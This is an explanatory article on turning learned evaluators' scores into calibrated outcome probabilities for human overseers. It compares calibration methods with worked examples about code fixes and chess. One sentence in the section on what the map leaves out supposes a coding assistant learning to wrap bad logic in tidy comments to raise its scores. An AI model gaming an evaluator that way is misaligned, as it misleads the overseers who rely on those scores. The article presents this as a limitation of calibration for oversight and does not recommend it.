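# Turning a learned evaluator's scores into outcome probabilities that human overseers can read

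## What a calibrated score tells an overseer

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, an event should happen in about 70% of the cases where the forecaster gives it a 70% chance. Many AI systems contain a learned evaluator, a trained model that scores positions, answers, plans or actions. A chess engine uses one to compare positions, and developers of language models use others to compare answers. These scores rank options, but most are not probabilities, so a person who has to act on one needs a way to interpret it. A calibration map provides this by converting each score to a probability. Engineers fit the map to past cases for which they know both the score and the outcome.

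Suppose a coding assistant proposes three fixes for a bug, and an evaluator gives them scores of 3.2, 1.1 and −0.4. An engineer has to decide whether to merge the first fix, test it by hand or throw it away. From the scores alone, she can tell that it ranks highest, but not whether it probably works or is only the least bad of three broken fixes.

If a learned evaluator gives a code fix a 3.2, that number is a raw score, which has not yet been mapped to a probability. The engineer who reads it is the overseer, the person who decides whether to accept, check or stop the work. She wants the probability of an outcome, in this case that the fix passes the project's tests. If the map turns 3.2 into 0.62, the probability is calibrated when about 62% of the fixes with that value pass. Discrimination is a separate quality. It is how well the scores separate cases that succeed from cases that fail,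 whatever the scale.

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, writes the condition for calibration as P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s for every s between 0 and 1. This means that among all cases X to which the model f gives the value s, the share with a positive outcome is s. The survey borrows an everyday example from the UK Met Office, whose website used to explain that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong. Checking the forecast requires a long run of days on which it was given. Likewise, an engineer who sees a fix fail after it was given a 62% chance of success has learned almost nothing about whether the map from scores to probabilities is accurate. The survey also reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, eight (53%) were followed by rain,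 so the forecaster was a little low in that range.

Meteorologists worked on calibration for decades before computer scientists did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because nobody could agree on how to measure a forecast's quality. He proposed what is now called the Brier score. Machine learning researchers took up the problem around 2000. Platt (1999) worked with support vector machines, classifiers whose output is a distance from a boundary, and fitted an S-shaped curve to turn that distance into a probability. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) tried the same curve on a wide range of other classifiers.

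### Ranking and probability

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−r), converts each of the three fixes' scores, r, to a number between 0 and 1. We can apply it to the original scores, after subtracting 3 from each, or after halving each.

| Raw score r | Logistic of r | Logistic of r − 3 | Logistic of r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

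The fixes are in the same order in every column, so an engineer can't use the ranking to decide whether to believe 0.96 or 0.55 for the first one. If she believed 0.96, she would merge it without a second look, but at 0.55 she would not.

Recalibrating scores with a strictly increasing function doesn't change their discrimination, which is how well they separate successes from failures. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the score of a randomly drawn success, S₁, is higher than the score of a randomly drawn failure, S₀. It is 1 for perfect separation and one half for none. *proxymate* (2026) proves in one line that recalibration preserves the AUC. If h is strictly increasing, then S₁ > S₀ exactly when h(S₁) > h(S₀), so the two events have the same probability. *The Manokhin Probability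 Matrix* (2026) states the same result for every map that never decreases, which is too broad, because a map that sends all scores to 0.4 never decreases but removes any ranking by making all the scores equal.

People who build evaluators mostly care about how the scores rank candidates, because they use the scores to pick the best one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that learning the true reward up to an increasing transformation is enough for this purpose. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) is about calibrating step verifiers, models that score unfinished reasoning step by step, but it grants that picking the best of N solutions does not require calibration.

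The training itself often leaves the scale open. A standard reward model (a model that scores a language model's answers) learns from pairs of answers in which a human marked the better one. The usual Bradley–Terry recipe sets the probability that the first answer wins to the logistic of r₁ − r₂. Add 10 to both scores and the difference stays put, so the training data cannot pin down where zero lies. The zero point can even drift from one question to the next. *InfAlign* (2024) reports a related problem. Its experiment took a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, scored 100 sampled answers for ten random prompts, and plotted each score against its rank among the answers to the same prompt. The relation differed from prompt to prompt, so that a given score could be near the top for one question and middling for another. (*InfAlign* calls this miscalibration, in a sense of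 its own: it compares scores with ranks, and no outcome comes into it.)

A reward model's raw scores can be far off when read as probabilities. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the logistic function to the raw scores of a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. This gave a probability of 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47. The model's AUC was 0.708, so its ranking of answers still carried information about correctness. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for a company, FuturixAI, and were comparing the reward model with their own product, so their comparisons should be read with care, but these figures depend only on the reward model's scores and on which answers were right.

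Choosing among finished evaluators doesn't help much either if people choose by how well each one ranks cases. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of predictive models had a reported figure for discrimination, but only 36% had one for calibration. According to *Forks Over Knives* (2020), one standard for tools that estimate the risk of reoffending counts an AUC of 0.70 as adequate. A judge using a tool that meets this standard knows that people with high scores reoffend more often than people with low scores, but not how often either group reoffends.

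An evaluator can be perfect at discrimination or calibration and still fail at the other. Suppose that 40 of 100 fixes work. One evaluator gives 0.90 to each of the 40 and 0.80 to each of the 60 that fail. It ranks the fixes perfectly, but an engineer who merges those marked 0.80 gets only broken ones. Another evaluator gives 0.40 to all 100. It is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of them work, but it doesn't help the engineer decide which to merge. The second evaluator still gets the better Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better), with 0.24 against 0.39. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed rates, is zero, an oddity that Agnihotri and Kapoor, and also Park and colleagues, point out.

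A badly calibrated model that ranks cases correctly is still more useful than a calibrated one that gives every case the same score, because its scores can be corrected. If it gives every positive case 0.90 and every negative case 0.80, mapping those scores to 1 and 0 makes its forecasts perfect. No function can make a constant score distinguish between cases. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the extreme example of a model that scores every positive case slightly above 0.5 and every negative case slightly below. Calibration and discrimination also differ in practice, though less sharply. In the experiments of *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, support vector machines ranked second on a calibration statistic, but they and logistic regression ranked only 15th to 17th on AUC, which measures discrimination. The paper calls discrimination "the hard part" and calibration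 "the fixable part". That seems right as long as someone has the outcome records needed to fix the calibration.

An overseer can act on a calibrated probability by comparing it with a threshold. Silva Filho and colleagues give the standard threshold, which is the loss from a false positive divided by the combined loss from a false positive and a false negative. She accepts anything above it. If merging a broken fix is four times as bad as discarding a good one, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the fix with a 62% chance goes to manual testing. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold drops to 0.5 and she merges it. When the losses change, she only has to recalculate the threshold, whereas with raw scores she would have to search the records for a new cut-off each time.

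### The five parts of a readable probability

An overseer can't safely use even a calibrated "62%" on its own. To be readable, the probability needs to come with the event it refers to, the reference population, the policy that acts next, the time horizon and the date of the data. If any of these is missing, two people can read the same number and expect different things.

A calibrated score gives the probability of whatever event somebody counted as success. A code fix can easily have a 90% chance of passing the tests but only a 50% chance of being preferred by a reviewer to the alternative. A reward model trained on human comparisons produces a score closer to the second probability, even if the overseer wants to know the first.

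The reference population is the set of cases from which the frequencies came. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a map for their own evaluator on 1,024 answers to maths problems of mixed difficulty, then applied it to problems that the answering model mostly failed. On those problems, the average mapped probability was 0.28, but the proportion of right answers was 0.17. The evaluator still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUC of 0.89. The subject matters as well as the difficulty. Before any map was applied, answers that the evaluator scored above 0.9 were right 87% of the time in maths and 74% in coding. Agnihotri and Kapoor attributed the gap to the limits of what a model can learn from reading code without running it.

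The policy is the model or player whose further actions help decide the outcome. It matters most for unfinished work. Park and colleagues define the success probability of a half-written solution as the chance that a particular language model, continuing from that point, reaches the correct answer. A strong model may reach it from a start where a weak one cannot. The step verifier receives the same text in both cases, because its input includes neither the model nor its sampling method. Finished work can also have a policy, if the coding assistant may revise its fix after a failed test.

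The time horizon covers how much time the policy has and when somebody checks the result. The time of the check matters because a fix can pass the tests tonight and bring down a server next month. The list includes the date of the data because everything else on it changes. Developers replace the assistant, the code base grows, and people report different bugs in autumn than in spring.

The public documentation for the chess engine Stockfish supplies all five. On its scale, an advantage of 1.0 pawn means a 50% chance of winning. The event is a win, and the population is a set of games from the project's testing system. The policy is Stockfish playing both sides, at 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the version is 15.1, released in December 2022. According to the same page, even a negative evaluation could end in a win against a weak opponent, and the curves relating evaluations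 to win probabilities will change as engines get stronger.

With invented numbers, the engineer's 3.2 might become:

Of 400 fixes the evaluator scored between 3.0 and 3.4, 248 (62%) passed the project's full test suite within an hour. The fixes were for bug reports on the company's payment code in August 2026, and the same coding assistant could revise each fix during that hour.

This is much longer than "3.2", but the extra detail shows the engineer which cases the 62% comes from. If today's bug is in the mobile app, or if the company switched to a cheaper assistant in September, she can see that those cases differ from hers. She may still use the 62% as a rough guide, but she knows she is assuming that it holds for her case too.

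### What the map leaves out

A map whose only input is the score cannot add information that the score lacked. Suppose half of the 400 fixes were database code, of which 90% passed, and half were interface code, of which 34% passed. The overall pass rate is 62%, so a perfectly calibrated map gives both kinds 0.62. That is below the engineer's threshold of 0.8, so she sends all the fixes to manual testing, even though she should merge the database fixes at once.

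Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, works out what this costs. Let q be a case's chance of success given everything observable about it, m the average of q over all cases with the same score, and z the probability that the map states. The expected Brier score is then

E[q(1 − q)] + E[(q − m)²] + E[(m − z)²].

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even after using every observable feature. The second is the grouping loss, which comes from giving unlike cases the same score and cannot be reduced by refitting the map on that score. The third is the error in the map, which better fitting can reduce to zero. For the 400 fixes the three terms are 0.1572, 0.0784 and 0, so a third of the total error comes from available information that the score left out. Knowing which part of the code a fix belongs to would remove that third. One can add this fact to the map as a second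 input or train a better evaluator. *proxymate* recommends replacing a score that ranks badly, since adjusting it afterwards cannot restore the information it lost.

The map also doesn't show why the evaluator gave 3.2, because it is fitted only to pairs of scores and outcomes. The score may reflect the logic of the fix, or it may reflect tidy comments and the fix's length, since reward models are known to pick up on length. If tidy fixes tended to pass in August, 62% is correct either way. But if the assistant later learns to write tidy comments around bad logic, an overseer who sees only the probability will have no warning of the change.

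Whether a calibrated score counts as interpretability depends on the definition. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose, and explainability as a representation of the underlying mechanism. A calibrated probability meets this definition of interpretability because it gives the output a meaning that bears directly on the decision. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a review for NIST, makes a similar distinction, using a car's "check engine" light as an example. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. "About 62% of fixes like this one pass" is clearly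 an interpretation in this sense.

There are also reasons to doubt that a calibrated score makes an evaluator interpretable. NIST also writes that interpretability can answer "why" a system made a decision, and recommends describing the reasons for a prediction when interpretability is lacking, which a probability does not do. For Broniatowski, an interpretation is formed by a person and is usually a simple gist, such as "essentially no chance of rain". A model output of 6.1342%, however well calibrated, is only the raw material for an interpretation. He also quotes a stricter definition from Rudin, which requires an interpretable model to have constraints on its form, such as obeying the known structure of its domain. Fitting a curve to the outputs of a large neural network does not constrain the network.

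Calibration arguably makes an evaluator's output interpretable but leaves the evaluator itself as opaque as before. That may be enough for the engineer with one fix to merge, but it isn't enough in other settings. US credit rules, which Broniatowski cites, require a lender who rejects an applicant to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors that went into the decision, even if the lender's default probabilities match the observed rates exactly.

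## Fitting the map from score to probability

Methods for fitting a calibration map differ in the shapes they can fit and in how many past cases they need. None of them can correct for data that records the wrong event or comes from the wrong kind of case.

### Collecting and splitting the data

The engineer first defines the event, for example that a code fix passes the full test suite within an hour. She does this before looking at any outcomes so that she can't pick the definition that makes the evaluator look best. She then collects pairs of scores and outcomes from the population in which people will use the probability, with the same kinds of bug, the same coding assistant and the same retry rules. Stockfish's win curve, for example, was fitted to the engine's games against itself, so it would mislead a club player about her own chances.

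The pairs used to fit the map should not come from the evaluator's training data. An evaluator usually separates successes from failures better on those cases than on new ones, so a map fitted to them overstates the probability of success at high scores. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, warn that using the same cases for training and calibration can lead to such overfitting. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a separate validation set and assume that it comes from the same distribution as the cases the model will later be used on.

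Setting data aside to fit the map leaves less for training, which is a drawback when outcomes are scarce. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five calibration methods on 21 classifiers and took the calibration cases out of the training data, so each calibrated model trained on fewer cases than its uncalibrated counterpart. They point out that this makes it hard to tell how much of a change in performance is due to the map.

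The engineer also needs a separate set of cases to test the finished map, and she should split the file by whole game, prompt or user. If an assistant writes ten fixes for one bug, and five go into the fitting set and five into the test set, the test set will contain near-copies of cases used for fitting. The map will then look more accurate than it will be on new bugs.

She then fits the map and stores it with the date, the evaluator's version and the definition of the event. The lowest and highest scores in the file are worth storing too, because the map is a guess outside that range.

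### Related cases count for less

If n independent cases share a true success rate p, the observed rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 70% and 100 cases, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 79%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

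Cases from one game or prompt are not independent. All the positions in a chess game share its result, so 80 positions from one game record a single outcome. Fixes for the same bug are a milder example, since an easy bug makes all of them more likely to pass. If n cases fall into groups of m, and the outcomes of two cases in the same group have correlation ρ, a standard approximation for the effective number of cases is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

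If 400 fixes, of which 62% passed, came from 40 bugs with ten fixes each, and the correlation between fixes for the same bug was 0.5, they would count as about 73 independent fixes. The standard error of the 62% would be 5.7 points instead of 2.4. The engineer would get a more precise estimate from one fix for each of 100 new bugs. The same caution applies to the calibration data of Park and colleagues, which has a very large number of rows but comes from only 500 sampled maths questions. They had a language model write several solutions to each question and continued each solution repeatedly from every step.

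### Logistic and temperature scaling

Platt's method, logistic scaling, uses the map

p = σ(ar + b),

where r is the raw score and σ is the logistic function. The number a sets how steep the curve is and b moves it sideways. The engineer picks the pair that gives the lowest log loss on her file. The log loss of one case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the map gave to what actually happened. A fix with a stated 62% chance costs 0.48 if it passes and 0.97 if it fails.

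This S-shaped curve has a justification, which Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, recall in one line. It is the right shape if the scores of successes and the scores of failures both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Call the two means μ₁ and μ₀, the variance s² and the overall success rate π. Bayes' rule then gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(π/(1 − π)) + (μ₁ − μ₀)r/s² − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/(2s²),

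which is a straight line in r. Suppose passing fixes score 3 on average and failing fixes 1, both with a standard deviation of 2, and 47.5% of fixes pass. Then a = 0.5 and b = −1.1, and the engineer's scores of 3.2, 1.1 and −0.4 become 0.62, 0.37 and 0.21. The formula also shows why the population matters. If the overall pass rate drops to 30% and the two score distributions stay the same, b should fall by about 0.75, and a score of 3.2 should then map to 0.44.

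Logistic scaling needs less data than most methods because it estimates only two numbers. When it fails, the usual reason is that the true relation has another shape, such as one with a long flat stretch, and more data won't fix that. In a very small dataset, every success may score higher than every failure. The log loss then keeps falling as *a* grows, and the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1. When the two variances differ, the log odds also contain a term in r². Berta and colleagues include a method with this extra term, quadratic scaling, though its curve can turn back down at extreme scores.

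If an evaluator already outputs a probability p, the engineer should apply the formula to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because setting a = 1 and b = 0 then leaves a good probability unchanged. If she applies it to p itself, no choice of a and b gives p back over the whole range, so the formula distorts even perfectly calibrated probabilities. The popular library scikit-learn applies it to p, and in Berta and colleagues' tests on classical tabular classifiers, that version made the predictions worse on the whole.

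Temperature scaling drops b and divides the logit z by a single number T:

p = σ(z/T).

Dividing a logit of 3 by a temperature of 2 gives a logit of 1.5, which lowers the probability from 95% to 82%. Temperatures above 1 pull every probability towards 50%, and temperatures below 1 push them away from it. With several options, the same temperature divides all the logits, so the ranking of the options doesn't change.

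Guo and colleagues introduced this use of temperature, and it worked well on their image classifiers. On a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, it cut expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which has a weight for every pair of classes, raised the same network's error to 25.5%. It had 10,100 parameters to fit on only 5,000 validation images.

Temperature scaling always maps a logit of zero to 50%. This is reasonable for a classifier that is too extreme in both directions, but not for a reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. A temperature of 6.4 would turn the engineer's 3.2 into 62%, as the logistic map did, but it would give her other two fixes 54% and 48%, when their chances are 37% and 21%.

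### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning, which Guo and colleagues credit to Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), assumes no particular curve. The engineer divides the scores into ranges, or bins, and gives every case in bin m the same probability:

θₘ = successes in bin m / cases in bin m.

Binning can follow any shape, even one that goes up and then down, as long as the bins are narrow enough. But each bin's estimate uses only the cases in that bin. With 100 independent cases in a bin and a true rate of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 525 cases. Bins of equal width can be almost empty at extreme scores. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this, but they can be very wide where scores are rare.

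The probability also jumps at the edge of each bin. If one bin ends at 3.0, fixes scored 2.99 and 3.01 may get quite different probabilities, while fixes scored 3.01 and 3.39 get the same one. Giving the same probability to cases whose true chances differ adds to the Brier score, and the amount it adds is called the grouping loss. If half the cases in a bin have a 30% chance and half have a 50% chance, giving them all 40% adds 0.01.

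Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. It looks for the function g with the smallest sum of squared errors,

Σ(yᵢ − g(rᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a higher score may never get a lower probability. The standard procedure sorts the cases by score and looks for neighbours in the wrong order. It merges them, gives the merged block its average success rate, and repeats until nothing is out of order.

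Four equal groups of cases, ordered from lowest to highest score, might have success rates of 10%, 40%, 30% and 80%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the procedure pools them at 35%. The rates are now 10%, 35%, 35% and 80%. They never fall as the score rises, so the procedure stops. If the 40% group had three times as many cases as the 30% group, the pooled rate would be 37.5%.

*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) notes that isotonic regression avoids errors from a wrong assumption about the distribution of scores but is more likely to overfit. The map is least reliable at the ends of the scale. If the ten highest-scoring fixes in the file all passed, the map gives them a probability of 1, and a single later failure in that range makes the log loss infinite. Pooling also assigns the same probability to different scores, which loses some of the ranking.

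Centred isotonic regression removes most of the ties. It places each block's rate at the block's average score and draws straight lines between these points. If the four groups have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the pooled rate of 35% for the middle two groups is placed at 2.5. A score of 2 then gets 27% and a score of 3 gets 50%, where the ordinary method gives both 35%. The observed rates in those two groups were 40% and 30%, the reverse order, so the restored ranking rests only on the assumption that higher scores are better.

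### Beta calibration

Some evaluators are overconfident at only one end of the scale. Beta calibration, a method that Kull, Silva Filho and Flach published in 2017, handles this with separate weights for the two ends:

q = σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c).

Here p is the evaluator's probability and q is the corrected one. The formula follows from assuming that the probabilities given to successes and to failures each have a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The method requires a and b to be at least 0, so that q never falls as p rises. If a = b, the map reduces to logistic scaling on the logit. If a = b = 1 and c = 0, q equals p.

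With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, beta calibration lowers an original 95% to 81% but leaves an original 5% at 5%. A temperature that lowered the 95% to 81% would also raise the 5% to 19%. Beta calibration has only three parameters, so it needs little more data than logistic scaling. Its input must be between 0 and 1, so the engineer has to convert a reward model's raw score first. In that conversion, the computer rounds the probabilities for very large scores to exactly 1, which makes those scores indistinguishable.

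### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction gives two probabilities for each case, whereas the methods so far give only one, however little data lies behind it. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) describes the version that uses held-out calibration data. For a new case, the engineer adds its score to the calibration data as if the outcome were a failure, fits isotonic regression, and reads off the case's probability, p₀. She then repeats the fit as if the outcome were a success to get p₁, which is always higher than p₀.

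If each of the four groups had ten cases, the pooled block would have 7 successes out of 20. For a new case that scores between the two middle groups, counting it as a failure gives p₀ = 7/21, or 33%, and counting it as a success gives p₁ = 8/21, or 38%. With 1,000 cases in each group, the two numbers would differ by only 0.05 percentage points. The published merging formula, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), combines them into a single figure, which is 36% with ten cases per group.

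The method is attractive because it guarantees that one of the two numbers, p₀ or p₁, is perfectly calibrated if all the cases, including the new one, are independent draws from the same distribution. That distribution can be anything. But in the proof, the calibrated number is p₁ when the case succeeds and p₀ when it fails, so an overseer can't know in advance which one to use. The guarantee therefore helps her only when the two are close. It also doesn't hold if the file consists of many fixes for the same few bugs, because those cases aren't independent.

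Vovk and Petej recommend keeping both numbers, because a wide gap shows that the fit is fragile. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise describes the gap as widening when isotonic regression overfits a small file. The gap is not a margin of error, though. In the example it is about 5 points, while the standard error of a 35% rate from 20 cases is nearly 11.

### How the methods compare

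Berta and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. They judged each map by how much it lowered the Brier score, and also calculated how often it beat the others. No map can improve the discrimination of the original scores, so any drop in the Brier score has to come from better calibration.

On problems with two outcomes, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling, logistic scaling on the logit, and beta calibration. All three fit smooth curves with two or three parameters. The team invented quadratic scaling but not the other two. A spline, which is a smooth curve with a penalty for sharp bends, came fourth. Methods based on bins did worse, and on many problems they were worse than leaving the scores unchanged.

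Guo and colleagues found that histogram binning usually gave a lower expected calibration error than isotonic regression. That error is an average over bins, and Berta and colleagues warn that it favours binning methods. A map can lower it while making the predictions worse overall.

Manokhin and Grønhaug reached a partly different ranking. In their tests, Venn-Abers prediction reduced log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and logistic scaling by 9.8%. Beta calibration helped in 67% of cases and logistic scaling in only half. Isotonic regression made log loss slightly worse but lowered the Brier score by 3.7%. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 would produce this pattern, since log loss penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily than the Brier score does.

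In Berta and colleagues' tests on tabular data, Venn-Abers prediction barely improved on the original scores. Manokhin and Grønhaug used different measures and classifiers. Their classifiers included weak ones such as naive Bayes, which did worse than always predicting the overall success rate, leaving more room for a map to improve their scores. Beta calibration did well in both studies, so it is a sensible default for an evaluator that outputs probabilities.

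Manokhin and Grønhaug also found that strong classifiers often gain nothing from calibration. It generally worsened the log loss of CatBoost, a leading method for tabular data. In Berta and colleagues' tests, no calibration method consistently improved the classical tabular classifiers, but the best methods usually improved the more advanced tabular models. These results are a reason to include the unchanged score in the comparison whenever it is already a probability. Neither study tested reward models or LLM judges, so their rankings are only a starting point for those.

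### When one score is not enough

A map from the score alone gave database and interface fixes the same 62%, though 90% of the database fixes and 34% of the interface fixes passed. To separate them, the engineer can add the type of code to the logistic map:

p = σ(ar + b + cx),

where x is 1 for database code and 0 for interface code. Setting c to about 2.86 separates the 90% from the 34%. If the score is also more informative for one type than for the other, she can let a differ between them.

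Besides the type of task, natural inputs to the map are the stage of the work and the policy that acts next. The same chess advantage can imply different winning chances in the opening and when few pieces are left. For unfinished work, a map fitted to pooled outcomes from a strong and a weak model may be wrong for both, so the engineer can fit a separate map for each model or add the model as an input. Park and colleagues found that maps based only on a step verifier's score often failed on harder problems, and that adding the question type and the step's position helped there.

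Features of the text can also help predict when a score is reliable. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict when an LLM judge's score would be close to a human expert's, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic. They used the predictions to choose and weight judges, not to calibrate scores, but the same features could go into a calibration map.

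Vovk and colleagues note that isotonic regression can work with two scores at once, so a second evaluator's score can be an input too. The map is then required to give one case at least as high a probability as another only when both of its scores are at least as high. Vovk and colleagues did not test this in that paper.

Each extra input divides the data into smaller groups. Two types of code, three stages and two assistants make 12 combinations, so 400 fixes leave about 33 for each, with a standard error of about 8 points at a 70% rate. A logistic map with one added term per input shares data across the combinations but assumes that the inputs' effects are additive. More flexible methods don't necessarily do better. When Berta and colleagues used boosted decision trees as calibration maps, simple curves usually beat them, even with the score as the only input. Using shallower trees and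 requiring that the probability never decrease as the score rises both helped. The engineer should keep an input only if it lowers the log loss on prompts or bugs that she held out.

### Giving a range with quantile regression

Even with extra inputs, cases that look alike to the map can have different chances of success. Quantile regression describes this spread. For a chosen level β, such as 0.1, it fits a value q to observed success rates y by minimising the average of

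β · max(0, y − q) + (1 − β) · max(0, q − y).

At β = 0.1, guessing too high gives nine times the loss of guessing too low by the same amount. Suppose a half-finished solution has a 30% success rate. A guess of 50% gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a guess of 10% gives a loss of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The average loss is lowest when a tenth of the success rates lie below the guess q and the rest lie above it. Fitting β = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gives a low value, a median and a high value. Park and colleagues use these three levels as an example, and rely on the low value when underestimating a problem's difficulty would be harmful.

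The method needs a success rate for each case rather than a single pass or failure, because a quantile of zeros and ones is itself normally 0 or 1. Park and colleagues estimate these rates by having the language model continue from the same point many times and counting the correct answers. With only eight continuations, the estimate of a true 50% rate would have a standard error of 18 percentage points, and part of the fitted range would be sampling noise.

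The range also leaves out uncertainty about the map itself. To estimate this uncertainty, the engineer can draw whole bugs at random from her file, with replacement, until she has as many as the file contains, and then refit the map. She can repeat this a few hundred times. The spread of the fitted probabilities shows how much they depend on which bugs were in the file. This also works with single outcomes.

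### Training the evaluator to give probabilities

Developers can also train the evaluator to output a probability from the start. For this they need a proper scoring rule, which is a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score is an example. If the true chance is q and the model states p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

If an outcome has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error has slope 2(p − q) in p, so it is lowest when p = q. This makes squared error a proper loss. Log loss is also proper, but absolute error is not. If a fix has a 62% chance of working, forecasting 62% gives an expected absolute error of 0.47, while forecasting 100% gives 0.38, so a model trained on absolute error learns to exaggerate.

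Training with a proper rule does not make a model calibrated, though. Guo and colleagues found that networks trained on log loss were badly overconfident. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, and on new cases that confidence is often misplaced. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting on log loss, so its classifications improved as its probabilities got worse. A proper rule's guarantee applies to the average loss over the whole population, and a large network can fit its training sample so closely that it lowers the loss there without lowering that average.

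Training can reduce the grouping loss, which no later map on the score alone can do, because the evaluator processes the whole case and can learn that database fixes pass more often. But training takes far more outcomes, and the developers have to repeat some of it when the population changes. An engineer can refit a two-parameter map in seconds and keep separate maps for different teams that use the same evaluator. As a compromise, Park and colleagues retrain only the last layer of a step verifier.

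If there are enough outcomes, it makes sense to train the evaluator with a proper scoring rule, then fit a small map on held-out cases and keep the map only if it helps. When there are a few hundred outcomes and somebody else built the evaluator, fitting a map is usually the only practical choice.

### Choosing a method

The engineer can start by plotting success rates against scores in a few wide bins to see what shape the map should have. The numbers in the table are rough guides based on the standard errors above. They refer to independent cases, so 100 fixes for one bug would belong in the top row.

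| Independent cases | Relation between score and outcome | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Too few cases to tell | State the overall success rate and its standard error | Gives every case the same number |
| 50 to 200 | Logits too extreme on both sides, with zero meaning about 50% | Temperature scaling | Cannot move the zero point |
| 100 to 1,000 | One S-shaped rise, with zero in an arbitrary place | Logistic scaling on the raw score or logit | Wrong wherever the true curve has another shape |
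| 200 to 1,000 | Probabilities off at one end only | Beta calibration | Needs an input between 0 and 1 |
| Over 1,000 | Steady rise with bends or flat stretches | Centred isotonic regression or a spline | Overfits where scores are rare |
| Over 1,000 | Steady rise, and the overseer wants a warning when the fit is fragile | Venn-Abers prediction | Readers may take the gap for a margin of error |
| Several hundred per bin | Rises and then falls | Histogram binning, after looking for a missing input | Jumps at the edges of bins |
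| At least 100 per group | Different success rates at the same score | Logistic scaling with extra inputs | Small groups give unstable estimates |
| Many cases, each with repeated runs | Similar cases with widely different success rates | Quantile regression | Counting noise widens the range |

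## Checking the probabilities and noticing when they go stale

After the engineer fits a map, she tests it on bugs she didn't use to fit it. If the map passes, she knows that it worked for the fixes the assistant was writing when she drew the test set. It can stop working when different bugs arrive, when somebody starts picking the best of several fixes, or when developers train the assistant to get higher scores.

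### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed success rates against stated probabilities. The engineer sorts the test cases into bins by stated probability, then plots each bin's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and its share of successes on the vertical axis. A point on the diagonal means the two values match, and a point below it means the stated probability was too high. If the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, the probabilities are too extreme at both ends, which temperature scaling can correct.

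Each point needs an error bar, because the point for a small bin can miss the diagonal by chance. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, draws bars of one standard error for 500 simulated cases in ten bins. Bars of that length contain the true rate only about two-thirds of the time, so around three of the ten points should miss the diagonal by more than their bars even if the map is perfect. If the average stated probability in a bin is 85% and 20 of 25 fixes passed, the observed rate is 80% with a standard error of 8 points, so the 5-point gap is no evidence against the map. If 400 of 500 passed, the standard error would be 1.8 points, and the same gap would be hard to explain by chance.

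A reliability diagram also depends on where its bins begin and end. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width and got three very different diagrams. They recommend using isotonic regression to choose the bins. For one forecasting system, this method grouped all forecasts between about 17% and 38% into one bin, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and those between about 40% and 81% into another, where it rained 48% of the time. But an isotonic curve can never fall, so it can't reveal when an evaluator gives its highest scores to worse cases.

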